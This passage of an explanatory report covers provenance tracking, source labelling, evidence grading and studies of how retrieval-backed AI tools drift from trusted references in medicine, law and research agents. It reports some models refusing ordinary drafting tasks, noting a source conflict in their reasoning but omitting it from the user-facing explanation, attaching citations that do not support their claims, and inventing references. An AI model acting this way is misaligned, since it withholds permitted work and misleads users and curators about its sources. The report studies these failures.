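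The designer may also want the model to report the conflict, so that a curator can find the faulty entry. Luo, Rath and colleagues tested this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) with GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They chose questions on health, psychology and economics that every model reliably answered correctly, then wrote documents supporting a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models usually adopted the document's answer, although GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept the correct answer more often than the others. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

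Luo and colleagues then put the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the claim, while Sonnet 5 more often refused. A correction in the text is more useful to a curator than a refusal, if the tool records the correction.

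In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so the user would not see the disagreement. Luo and colleagues gave the models no standing instructions, so their study leaves open how much a request to report conflicts would help.

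## Recording and labelling where each statement came from

A model can note a conflict in its reasoning and leave it out of its explanation, so a tool shouldn't rely on the model's account of its sources. The program around the model has to keep a running record of where each statement came from. This *provenance record* is for curators, auditors and other programs, and can be as detailed as they need. The reader sees a short *provenance label*, such as "Hospital drug database, reviewed March 2023". The program should produce the label from the record, so that a doctor who doubts the label can check the record.

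### The minimum record

Take the invented drug X again. A tool that follows strict precedence answers that adults should take no more than 40 mg a day. To reconstruct that answer later, an auditor would need at least these details:

| Field | Entry for this answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | Drug X row, hospital drug database | A curator can find the entry and correct it |
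| Version and date | Version 7, reviewed March 2023 | The row may have changed since |
| Passage | "Adults: maximum 40 mg daily" | The auditor can compare the exact words |
| Tier | Curated | It explains why this source prevailed |
| Retrieval time | December 4, 2026, 09:15 | A warning issued at noon came too late for this answer |
| Transformations | Program turned the row into text, model rewrote it | An error may have entered at either step |
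| Model | Name and version | One release may have a fault that others lack |

The record also has to include the finished sentence so that it can be compared with the passage. It has to store the passage itself, not just a link, because the linked page may change, as can happen with the StatPearls planner. The recorded tier should be the one that applied at the time, even if the hospital later stops trusting the source.

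### Writing the record in PROV

A standard vocabulary for such records already exists. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a recommendation from the consortium that sets standards for the web, builds every record from three kinds of thing. The documentation for prov, a software library for the Python language, quotes the definitions, which in short are:

- An *entity* is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a document or a dataset.
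- An *activity* takes place over time and acts on or with entities, such as running a program.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organization or a piece of software.

Because an entity has fixed aspects, versions 6 and 7 of a database row are two entities. Part of the drug X record could look like this in Turtle, a common notation for graphs. The terms that start with "prov" belong to the standard, and the tool's designer chose those that start with "ex":

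```
ex:answer1   a prov:Entity ;
             prov:value "Adults should take no more than 40 mg of drug X a day." ;
             prov:wasGeneratedBy    ex:writing1 ;
             prov:wasDerivedFrom    ex:drugX_v7 .
```

ex:drugX_v7  a prov:Entity ;
             prov:value "Adults: maximum 40 mg daily" ;
             prov:wasRevisionOf     ex:drugX_v6 ;
             prov:wasAttributedTo   ex:pharmacists ;
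             ex:tier "curated" .

ex:writing1  a prov:Activity ;
             prov:used              ex:drugX_v7 , ex:paper2026 ;
             prov:endedAtTime       "2026-12-04T09:15:08Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
             prov:wasAssociatedWith ex:languageModel .
```

The first block describes the answer, the second the database row, and the third the step in which the model wrote the answer. A full record would describe the retrieval as a separate activity with its own time. PROV has no term for a source tier, so the designer has to add one.

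The writing step *used* both the database row and the 2026 paper, but the answer *was derived from* the row alone. PROV treats these as different relations because a step can use an input that doesn't affect its output. A program can reliably record which passages it put in the prompt, but it can't observe which of them shaped the sentence. If it records a derivation from every passage in the prompt, it will be recording guesses as facts.

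PROV also distinguishes quotation from other kinds of derivation. In *The wasQuotedFrom relationship*, an exchange with Miles (2013) about the draft primer, Chuck Morris pointed out that the relation should start from the quotation itself, not from the document that contains it. A tool whose answers mix copied and rewritten text can then mark a copied dose as a quotation and the explanation around it only as derived.

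The record is most useful when a source turns out to be wrong. In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), someone corrects a dataset and a new chart replaces the old one. The record links each chart to the version of the data used to make it. If the pharmacists correct the drug X row, the hospital can use the same kind of link to find every answer that relied on version 7.

A *nanopublication* packages a single claim with its provenance, so other systems can reuse both. It has three parts. For drug X, the assertion would be that the maximum adult dose is 40 mg a day. The provenance would state where the pharmacists got that figure, and the publication information would state who created the package and when. The nanopublication's identifier can include a code computed from the contents, so a program can detect if anyone has changed 40 to 400. This check works on the stored claim,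 but not once a model has rewritten it in a new sentence.

This much detail is hard to read. Al Mustafa (2025), in the thesis *From Metadata to Meaning*, notes that even "Apple X has a weight of 204.56 grams" takes many separate links in a well-built knowledge graph, many of which mean nothing to users. Al Mustafa builds a graph of publications and datasets from the Biodiversity Exploratories, a German research program, and groups its links into *semantic units*, named parts of the graph that make sense to a person. A tool could group its provenance links in the same way, keeping all of them for programs but showing readers only the source, date and tier.

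### Three ways to attach a label

Suppose the model writes, "Adults should take no more than 40 mg of drug X a day, or 20 mg if they have kidney disease." The database supports the 40 mg limit, but the model added the 20 mg limit from memory, and it may be wrong. It would be false to label the whole sentence "curated", but each of the usual ways of attaching labels can make this mistake.

*Carrying identifiers through the pipeline* means giving each passage an identifier and keeping it attached at every later step. This is reliable as long as ordinary code copies the text. When a model rewrites the passage, the program still has a record of the input, but it can't tell whether everything in the output came from the passage. The clause about kidney disease therefore gets the database's identifier and the "curated" label that goes with it.

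*Asking the model to cite as it writes* can give finer labels, since the model can put the citation right after "40 mg a day". But it can also put the citation at the end of the sentence, where it seems to cover the whole sentence. The program can catch invented sources by rejecting any identifier it didn't supply. This check can't catch a real identifier attached to the wrong claim, or post-rationalization, in which the model cites a passage that merely agrees with an answer it already had.

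*Matching sources afterwards* works even if the tool kept no record. A program compares each finished sentence with the available passages and attaches the closest one. If it compares embeddings, the drug X sentence will probably match the database row despite the extra clause, and a sentence that gives 400 mg might match it too. A language model that judges whether the passage supports the sentence should do better, particularly if the program first splits the sentence into separate claims.

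Even a correct match shows only that the sentence agrees with the source. If the model recalled 40 mg from training, the match would still produce the label "from the hospital database". That label would help a doctor who wants to know whether the hospital's pharmacists endorse 40 mg, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how the tool arrived at the dose. "Agrees with the hospital database" would be accurate for both.

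Paraphrase can also make a label false without adding anything from memory. These changes are invented, but each is easy to miss:

| Curated text | Model's sentence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Consider drug X for adults | Adults should take drug X | A weak recommendation became a strong one |
| No more than 40 mg a day | 40 mg a day | A limit became a dose |
| Safe for adults under 65 | Safe for adults | The age limit disappeared |

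In all three cases the source is correct and much of its wording remains, so an identifier check would pass and a similarity score would be high.

Combining the methods can cover some of these gaps. The model cites a passage for each claim, the program looks up the passage's tier in its own records, and a separate check compares the claim with the passage. A claim that fails this check should lose its "curated" label. "No source found" is a better replacement than "model memory", because the model may have taken the claim from a passage that the check wrongly rejected.

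### SCEPTER's chain from recommendation to paper

*Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that turns a written case description into recommendations backed by PubMed papers, keeping track of the papers' identifiers throughout. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, proposes three hypotheses about the case and writes three searches for each. The program ranks the papers it finds, and the model screens out irrelevant ones and breaks the remaining abstracts into claims. Each claim keeps the PubMed number, title and year of its paper.

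The program then merges near-identical claims and scores each one on its relevance to the case, the quality of the study and how much literature exists on the hypothesis. It sets aside any claim that another claim equals or beats on all three scores and beats on at least one. From those that remain, the model writes up to five recommendations. Each recommendation *r* must trace back to a claim *e*, and each claim to a publication *p*:

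$$r \leftarrow e \leftarrow p$$

The system excludes any recommendation without such a path. Bâra and Oprea ran it on 150 cases from a university counselling service. On average it kept 53 papers, extracted 69 claims, selected seven and made three recommendations.

This rule is useful because the PubMed numbers attached to the claims come from the database, not the model, so a recommendation can't rest solely on a paper that doesn't exist. A psychologist can also trace a recommendation to the abstracts behind it and read them. However, the rule doesn't guarantee that those abstracts support the recommendation. Bâra and Oprea instruct the model to use only supported claims, but they don't describe a later step that compares the wording of a recommendation with the abstracts.

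The worked example of an anxious student who drinks five cups of coffee a day shows why such a step matters. One of the papers found that students who had increased their coffee consumption had higher scores for anxiety and insomnia. A recommendation that read "Cutting caffeine will relieve the anxiety" would have a valid path to that paper. But the study was observational, and students who sleep badly may drink more coffee. SCEPTER's question-answering module did say that the evidence was observational and couldn't establish a cause, but it said so in response to a specialist's question.

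The chain can also attach a paper to the opposite of what it found. SCEPTER merges two claims if a measure of shared wording reaches 0.8, and the merged claim keeps the higher-scoring text and the sources of both. Consider these two invented claims:

- Caffeine increases anxiety in university students.
- Caffeine decreases anxiety in university students.

They share five of their six words. If every word counted equally, their similarity would be 5/6, or 0.83, and SCEPTER would merge them. The actual measure gives rarer words more weight, so the score could fall on either side of the threshold. Bâra and Oprea state that claims this similar should not count as conflicts even if their directions differ. If SCEPTER merged these two, the study that found a decrease could appear as support for an increase. This probably doesn't happen often, since SCEPTER found only about four duplicates per case.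 The program could prevent it by merging only claims with the same direction.

Five psychologists gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 5 for how well the evidence justified the recommendations. That suggests the output looks good to professionals, but Bâra and Oprea don't report that anyone checked the recommendations against the papers. With three recommendations per case, a final check of each one against its abstracts would take only a few more model calls. It would still miss restrictions that appear only in the full text, because SCEPTER takes its claims from abstracts.

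### Statements that combine sources

Some sentences need two labels because they contain facts from two sources. In "The maximum dose is 40 mg, and the manufacturer has reported a shortage", the dose might come from the hospital database and the shortage from a news page. The tool can split this into two sentences and label each one.

Splitting doesn't work when the statement is a conclusion drawn from both sources. Suppose the database gives drug X a limit of 40 mg a day and a web page states that it comes in 20 mg tablets. The tool concludes that adults can take up to two tablets a day, which neither source states. If the page is out of date and the tablets now contain 40 mg, a patient who takes two will get 80 mg. A "curated" label would hide the conclusion's reliance on the web page, so the label should name both sources and use the tier of the weaker one.

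The opposite applies when two sources each support the whole statement independently. A limit that appears both in the database and on a web page is no less trustworthy for being on the web page, so the label can take the stronger tier. If *T* is the tier, with higher numbers for more trusted sources, the two rules combine as follows:

$$T(s) = \max_{d \in D(s)} \; \min_{p \in d} \; T(p)$$

Here *D*(*s*) contains every set of facts sufficient to establish the statement *s*, and *p* is a fact in one of those sets. Let the hospital database have tier 4, national guidance 3, papers 2, other web pages 1 and model memory 0. The advice about two tablets needs the database and the web page, so its tier is 1. If the national medicines register, which counts as national guidance, also lists 20 mg tablets, then the database (tier 4) and the register (tier 3) are enough to establish the advice, and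 its tier rises to 3.

Applying this rule to everything would make the labels useless, because nearly every sentence depends on something that no curator has approved, such as that two times 20 is 40. The designer has to limit the calculation to facts that could plausibly be wrong and would change the advice if they were. Ordinary code should do the arithmetic, since the formula assumes that the conclusion follows from the facts.

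### Labels that grade the evidence

A tier describes where a statement came from, not how good the evidence for it is. A curated entry may accurately report that only one small study exists, and an unvetted web page may describe a large trial. Some tools therefore also grade the quality of the evidence.

In medicine, the usual model is the GRADE framework. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the framework grew out of an informal collaboration that began in 2000 to address the shortcomings of earlier grading systems. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if the studies are likely to be biased, disagree with one another, bear only indirectly on the question or give imprecise results, or if unfavorable studies have probably gone unpublished.

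BMJ Best Practice advises rating each outcome separately, because the quality of the evidence often varies between them. There might be strong evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure but weak evidence about kidney damage. The overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision, so strong evidence of a benefit doesn't raise it when the evidence about a critical harm is weak.

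SCEPTER uses a simpler scheme. It calls a recommendation "Strong" if at least two randomized trials or meta-analyses support it, "Moderate" if the support is mostly observational, and "Weak" if it comes mainly from case reports or expert opinion. Two small, badly run trials would be enough for a "Strong" label, though GRADE could rate their evidence low. If the system mistakenly merges two conflicting claims and counts their sources separately, two trials with opposite results could also produce a "Strong" recommendation.

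The most prominent quality label is EvidenceGrade, which OpenEvidence (2026) launched in July for its medical search service. The company describes it as a new method that builds on GRADE and complements formal reviews, which exist for only a fraction of clinical questions. Daniel Nadler, its chief executive, explained the procedure in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, and a model weighs the study designs, how far the results agree, how precise they are and how directly they apply. The answer receives one of five letters:

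| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-run prospective cohorts, or a current guideline with a strong recommendation |
| B | Appropriate designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or better designs with several serious limitations |
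| D | Case reports, laboratory or animal data, or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

The grade describes the evidence, so it doesn't show whether the answer reports that evidence correctly. An answer could cite three excellent trials, get an A and still state the wrong dose. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that an October 2026 editorial in the medical journal *JAMA* cautioned that the service's references don't guarantee that it has interpreted them correctly or that they apply to the patient.

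The criteria for an A also seem to mix the strength of a recommendation with the strength of the evidence behind it, which GRADE rates separately. A guideline panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for instance when a treatment might save a dying patient and carries little risk. If the system gives an A because the recommendation is strong, a doctor may think the evidence is strong too.

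A single letter for a whole answer loses more detail, because an answer may cover a drug's benefits, its harms and the patient's outlook, which GRADE would rate separately. iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* lists further weaknesses, which it attributes to OpenEvidence's own account. The search may miss studies with negative results, and the system may treat several papers on the same patients as independent, or count a trial twice, once by itself and once as part of a meta-analysis. iatroX sells a competing product, but these problems are familiar in evidence reviews, and a tool that grades within seconds has little chance to correct them.

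As of December 2026, no independent test of EvidenceGrade appears to have been published. One obstacle is access. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who couldn't examine the service because she lacked the US identification number that clinicians have.

Tests of other automatic graders give a rough idea of what is difficult. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review, reports that EvidenceGRADEr, a different system from EvidenceGrade, achieved an F1 score of 0.74 overall. It scored 0.78 on risk of bias but only 0.31 on inconsistency (whether the studies disagree). Another tool reached 90% accuracy on a similar criterion, though the review warns that the two are not directly comparable. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, language models' overall judgements of bias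 matched those of Cochrane reviewers 57.5% of the time for the effect of being assigned a treatment and 70% for the effect of adhering to it. None of these results transfers directly to EvidenceGrade, but a hospital should ask for its figures on each criterion, especially inconsistency.

*New feature why was this source cited* explains three of OpenEvidence's earlier, simpler source labels: "Highly Relevant", "Top Journal" and "New Research". "New Research" means that the work appeared within a year of the question, so the label would become misleading in a saved answer unless it also showed the date. "Top Journal" accurately describes the publisher, but a reader could easily mistake it for a judgment of the study.

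People can also assign the grade. At the library described in Harvard Medical School's *Grading Methodology*, two curators and a validating clinician grade each recommendation, and the library releases the full record once they agree. An automatic grader can cover far more questions than three people can. Readers can't tell from a label that shows only "A" or "Strong" whether people or software assigned the grade, so the label should also name who or what assigned it.

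## How far retrieved answers still depart from the trusted reference

A sentence can cite the right guideline and still misstate it. *Drift* occurs when the final answer departs from the trusted reference even though the tool had access to it. No single figure can measure drift, because the search, the citations and the answer can each go wrong without the others.

### Measuring the search, the citations and the answer

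The usual measure of a search is recall at *k*, where *k* is the number of passages the tool retrieves:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant passages among the top } k}{\text{all relevant passages}}$$

If each question has one right passage, this is simply the share of questions for which that passage is among the top *k*. Two more measures cover the citations:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

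$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that a citation supports}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

Agreement compares the answer with the trusted reference:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{answers that match the reference}}{\text{all answers}}$$

If the reference was available for every question, the drift rate is one minus the agreement rate. Many studies instead use a rating from 1 to 5 or count how many of the reference's essential facts the answer contains.

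Suppose a tool makes four factual statements about a hypothetical drug X. Two have citations that support them, one cites a page that doesn't contain the stated figure, and one has no citation. Citation precision is 2/3 and citation recall is 2/4. All four statements may still match the hospital's database, so agreement with the database can be perfect even when citations are wrong or missing.

Studies also differ in how strictly they apply these terms. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge is instructed to count a citation as relevant if the cited text supports "some key points" of the statement. Under that rule, a sentence that names the right drug but gives the wrong dose might pass.

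### One cancer guideline, with and without retrieval

Comparing a tool that can consult a guideline with a chatbot that can't reveals little about retrieval if the two run on different models. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) instead compared each model's answers with and without the guideline. Specialists wrote 50 questions on the 2021 German guideline for cancer of the oral cavity. Most asked for a fact or for the strength of a recommendation, and only 11 asked for a clinical decision or described a patient.

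Five models, all first released in 2025, answered with and without passages from the guideline. The search matched passages by both keywords and meaning, reranked the top 20 and put the best five in the prompt. Its recall at 5 was 92%.

Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the models tested, then compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged a hallucination if the answer contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or made up specifics.

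| | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Change (95% confidence interval) | Hallucination without | Hallucination with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% | 2% |
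| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% | 4% |

Overall, the share of answers containing hallucinations fell from 42% to 4%, with sharp drops in every model. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points. The gain was large in the three weaker models but not statistically significant in DeepSeek and GPT-5, which had less room to improve.

On 25 further questions about the same guideline, though, retrieval significantly improved both of those models. DeepSeek's score rose by 1.24 points from 3.68, and GPT-5's rose by 0.64 from 4.08. A pilot with 20 questions on a guideline about jaw necrosis also showed a large average gain. Whether a capable model can do without the guideline depends largely on how much of it the model learned in training, so a designer shouldn't assume that it can.

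Citation groundedness measures whether answers cite a place in the guideline that appears in the supplied passages. Retrieval raised it from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. The 0% baseline means little, because a model without passages can't cite a place in them. Three of the five models stayed below 60% with retrieval, so a clinician checking their answers would often have had no usable reference to start from.

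Vollmer and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly. Its accuracy rose from 4.44 to 4.96, and the judge flagged no hallucinations. Failed searches probably don't explain the whole 0.52-point difference. If the search missed the right section for four of the 50 questions, and each of those answers fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.32. DeepSeek would then have lost the other 0.20 points on questions where the search succeeded, perhaps because the other retrieved passages made its answers less accurate or because the right section was split across several passages.

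### What the failed blinding does to the ratings

Three oral and maxillofacial surgeons also rated the answers, and their ratings showed nearly the same accuracy gain, 0.61 points. They weren't supposed to know which answers had used the guideline, but citations had revealed this in an earlier round of the study, when a customized ChatGPT that held the guideline cited it in 89% of its answers and the other systems cited it in 6% to 25%. For the second round, a program removed the citations, and the surgeons rated the answers in a new random order. They still correctly guessed which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

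Removing the citations left other clues to which answers had used retrieval. Those answers averaged 264 words, compared with 484 for answers without retrieval. They also followed the guideline more closely, which a specialist with the reference answer at hand would notice.

The surgeons may have recognized these answers because they were better, so the failed blinding doesn't prove that the ratings are wrong. But a surgeon who expects guideline access to help may rate an answer more generously when it shows signs of that access, and the study can't separate this expectation from real quality. The customized ChatGPT's average rating rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second, which is some reason for concern. The surgeons agreed closely, but they could all have had the same expectation.

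The automated judge only partly addresses the risk of rater bias. The answers weren't labeled to show which had used retrieval, but the same clues may have affected its scores. Its accuracy scores correlated strongly with the surgeons' (0.81), but agreement with possibly biased raters doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. Such judges also tend to score long answers higher, though that bias would have worked against retrieval here.

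Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely most on figures computed from the search logs, then on the hallucination flags, and least on the accuracy ratings. That order is sensible, but the logs record only what the search found and what the model cited, so the evidence that the answers themselves improved still depends on someone's judgment.

### Where the answer loses the reference

Even when a guideline is in the collection, the answer may not follow it. The search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may ignore it, misread it or add a detail from its training data.

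Failed searches were the main problem in a study of two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowed carotid arteries. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, split the guidelines into 770 passages and gave four models the five closest passages for each of 85 questions. GPT-4o mini also answered the questions without any passages. Two specialists, one of whom had helped write the questions, rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

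GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with it, while its wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 70.6% correct and 10.6% wrong, but the differences between the four models, all from 2024, were not statistically significant.

One of the researchers then looked for the cause of each of the 50 wrong answers that the four models gave with retrieval:

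| Cause | Wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search failed | 40 (80%) | Confusing surgery on the carotid artery with stenting |
| Model reasoned badly from adequate passages | 8 (16%) | Misreading the age threshold for an operation to relieve brain swelling |
| Question was unclear | 2 (4%) | Asking when dual platelet inhibition is advisable, without describing the patient |

The 80% figure applies only to wrong answers. The specialists rated another 78 answers "inaccurate", meaning they had gaps or minor errors, but Vach and colleagues didn't analyze those. Misreadings and additions from memory may well be more common among them.

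A better search would probably have helped. In a separate test with 384 questions, the embedding model used in the main study found the right passage 74.7% of the time, while plain keyword search found it 82.0% of the time. A language model had written the questions from the passages and may have repeated their wording, which would favor keyword search. Vollmer and colleagues reached 92% with a combined search and reranking, which also suggests room for improvement, although they used a different guideline.

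A model may not use a relevant passage even after retrieving it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each step for 200 questions, making 80,502 judgments in total. Half the questions came from real patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the small model Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, answered each question with and without 16 passages from a broad collection including PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls.

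Each question had a reference answer with a list of must-have facts, and a passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them. The search did badly by this standard, especially on the long exam-style cases:

| Among the top 16 passages | All questions | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of passages that were relevant | 22% | 28% | 15% |
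| Miss rate: share of questions with no relevant passage | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Coverage: share of must-have facts with support | 33% | 40% | 26% |

GPT-4o then cited 49% of the relevant passages in its prompt, and Llama cited 28%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. A model can use a passage without citing it, so both may have used more of the relevant passages than they cited.

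Both models also cited works that weren't among the retrieved passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched for these works online and couldn't confirm 13% of GPT-4o's or 77% of Llama's. Many of Llama's had invented titles or authors.

### When retrieval makes an answer worse

In that study, retrieval slightly lowered the share of answers with no factual error, from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, neither model showed the improvement that designers usually expect.

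Some errors show how a true passage can lead to a false answer. Without retrieval, GPT-4o classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal, which matched the reference. With retrieval, it classified the level as abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that didn't fit the case. Asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, the standard dose in several retrieved studies designed to answer other questions. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character.

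Retrieval also led models to omit facts they would otherwise have included. When no retrieved passage supported a must-have fact, the share of such facts in Llama's answers fell from 51.3% without retrieval to 44.8% with it. When a passage supported the fact and Llama cited that passage, the share rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Llama seems to have limited its answers to what the passages covered, which is a serious weakness when they cover only a third of what a patient needs to know.

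GPT-4o was less easily misled but cited its sources no more reliably. When it cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were still true, compared with 97.1% when the passage was relevant. Most of these facts evidently came from its training, and it attached passages that didn't support them. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

Kim and colleagues used a small trained model to remove irrelevant passages and searched again with the language model's first answer as the query. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama's accuracy was 52.8% without retrieval, 62.0% with ordinary retrieval of 32 passages, and 64.8% with both changes, so the changes added under three points. They helped more on another set, MedQA, where ordinary retrieval of 32 passages lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 63.6% and the changes raised it to 74.0%. GPT-4o gained on only the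 two hardest of the five sets tested.

The filter missed about a third of the relevant passages when Kim and colleagues tested it. In a tool with a curated base, it could discard the guideline that the designer wanted the model to follow. Kim and colleagues also suggest that future systems might retrieve only when the model's knowledge seems insufficient. This could work for general medical questions, but not for a hospital's own dose limits, which the tool has to look up however confident the model is.

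### Legal research tools

Legal publishers have maintained curated databases for decades, and some advertised the AI tools built on them as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools on 202 preregistered questions between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large databases of cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles written by its publisher's lawyers.

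An answer counted as *grounded* if its key statements cited law that really supports them and applies to the question. This is stricter than requiring support from the passages in the prompt. For example, the correct answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided the matter, and *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A response counted as a hallucination if it was false or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations.

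| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | About 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Tool accepted a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

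A wrong answer could have several causes. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. But the pattern of causes for Westlaw was nearly the reverse of that in the stroke study, since its search often found useful cases that the model then misread. Westlaw cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. In another answer, it presented a company's announcement as the court's ruling.

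Ask Practical Law AI draws on a narrow, expert-written collection, but it still gave almost as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones. One answer cited the right article but got its rule wrong. It stated that people can sue the US government over certain acts by federal officers only if the officers were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests, while the article states that the act need not happen during any of these.

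Sources that didn't apply were often overruled cases or decisions from the wrong court. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision on vehicle searches as good law while citing the later case that had overturned it. The text of an overruled decision can still closely match a question, so the tool needs a separate record of whether each case is still valid.

Westlaw flags cases that are no longer good law, but several answers from its AI tool repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the answers first and then left out citations to flagged cases. If they are right, the safeguard left the overruled rule in the answer and removed the citation that would have let a lawyer spot the error.

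These products have changed since 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the results with caution. The wider problem seems to persist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. It also cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That count isn't an error rate, and it partly reflects wider use of AI and closer checking by courts.

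### Citations from research agents

Research agents run many searches and write a long report with links. A reader who clicks a few links will usually be reassured, because nearly all of them work. In Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a program extracted each sentence and its citation from such reports and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The test covered 14 models, including these:

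| | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer versions did not always do better, as the two Claude Opus models and the two larger GPT models show. Stronger models have appeared since the study came out in May 2026, and they may score differently.

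More searching made citations less likely to support the stated facts. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that did so fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance hardly changed. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different pages as the material accumulates. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

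The method probably overstates the problem. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. A fact also failed the support check if the judge was uncertain. The relevance check used only 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support check did the same, it would have missed facts further down. But the same rules applied at every search depth, so they don't easily explain why support fell so steeply with more searching.

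Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On a harder set of tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

SourceCheckup, an automated check of citations in medical answers, produced findings similar to those of Onweller and colleagues. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, SourceCheckup tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. Valid links didn't guarantee full support, even when the model used retrieval. The article also raises the question of whether a source suits the reader's situation, which neither test measures. A page can support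 a statement but describe patients unlike the patient in question.

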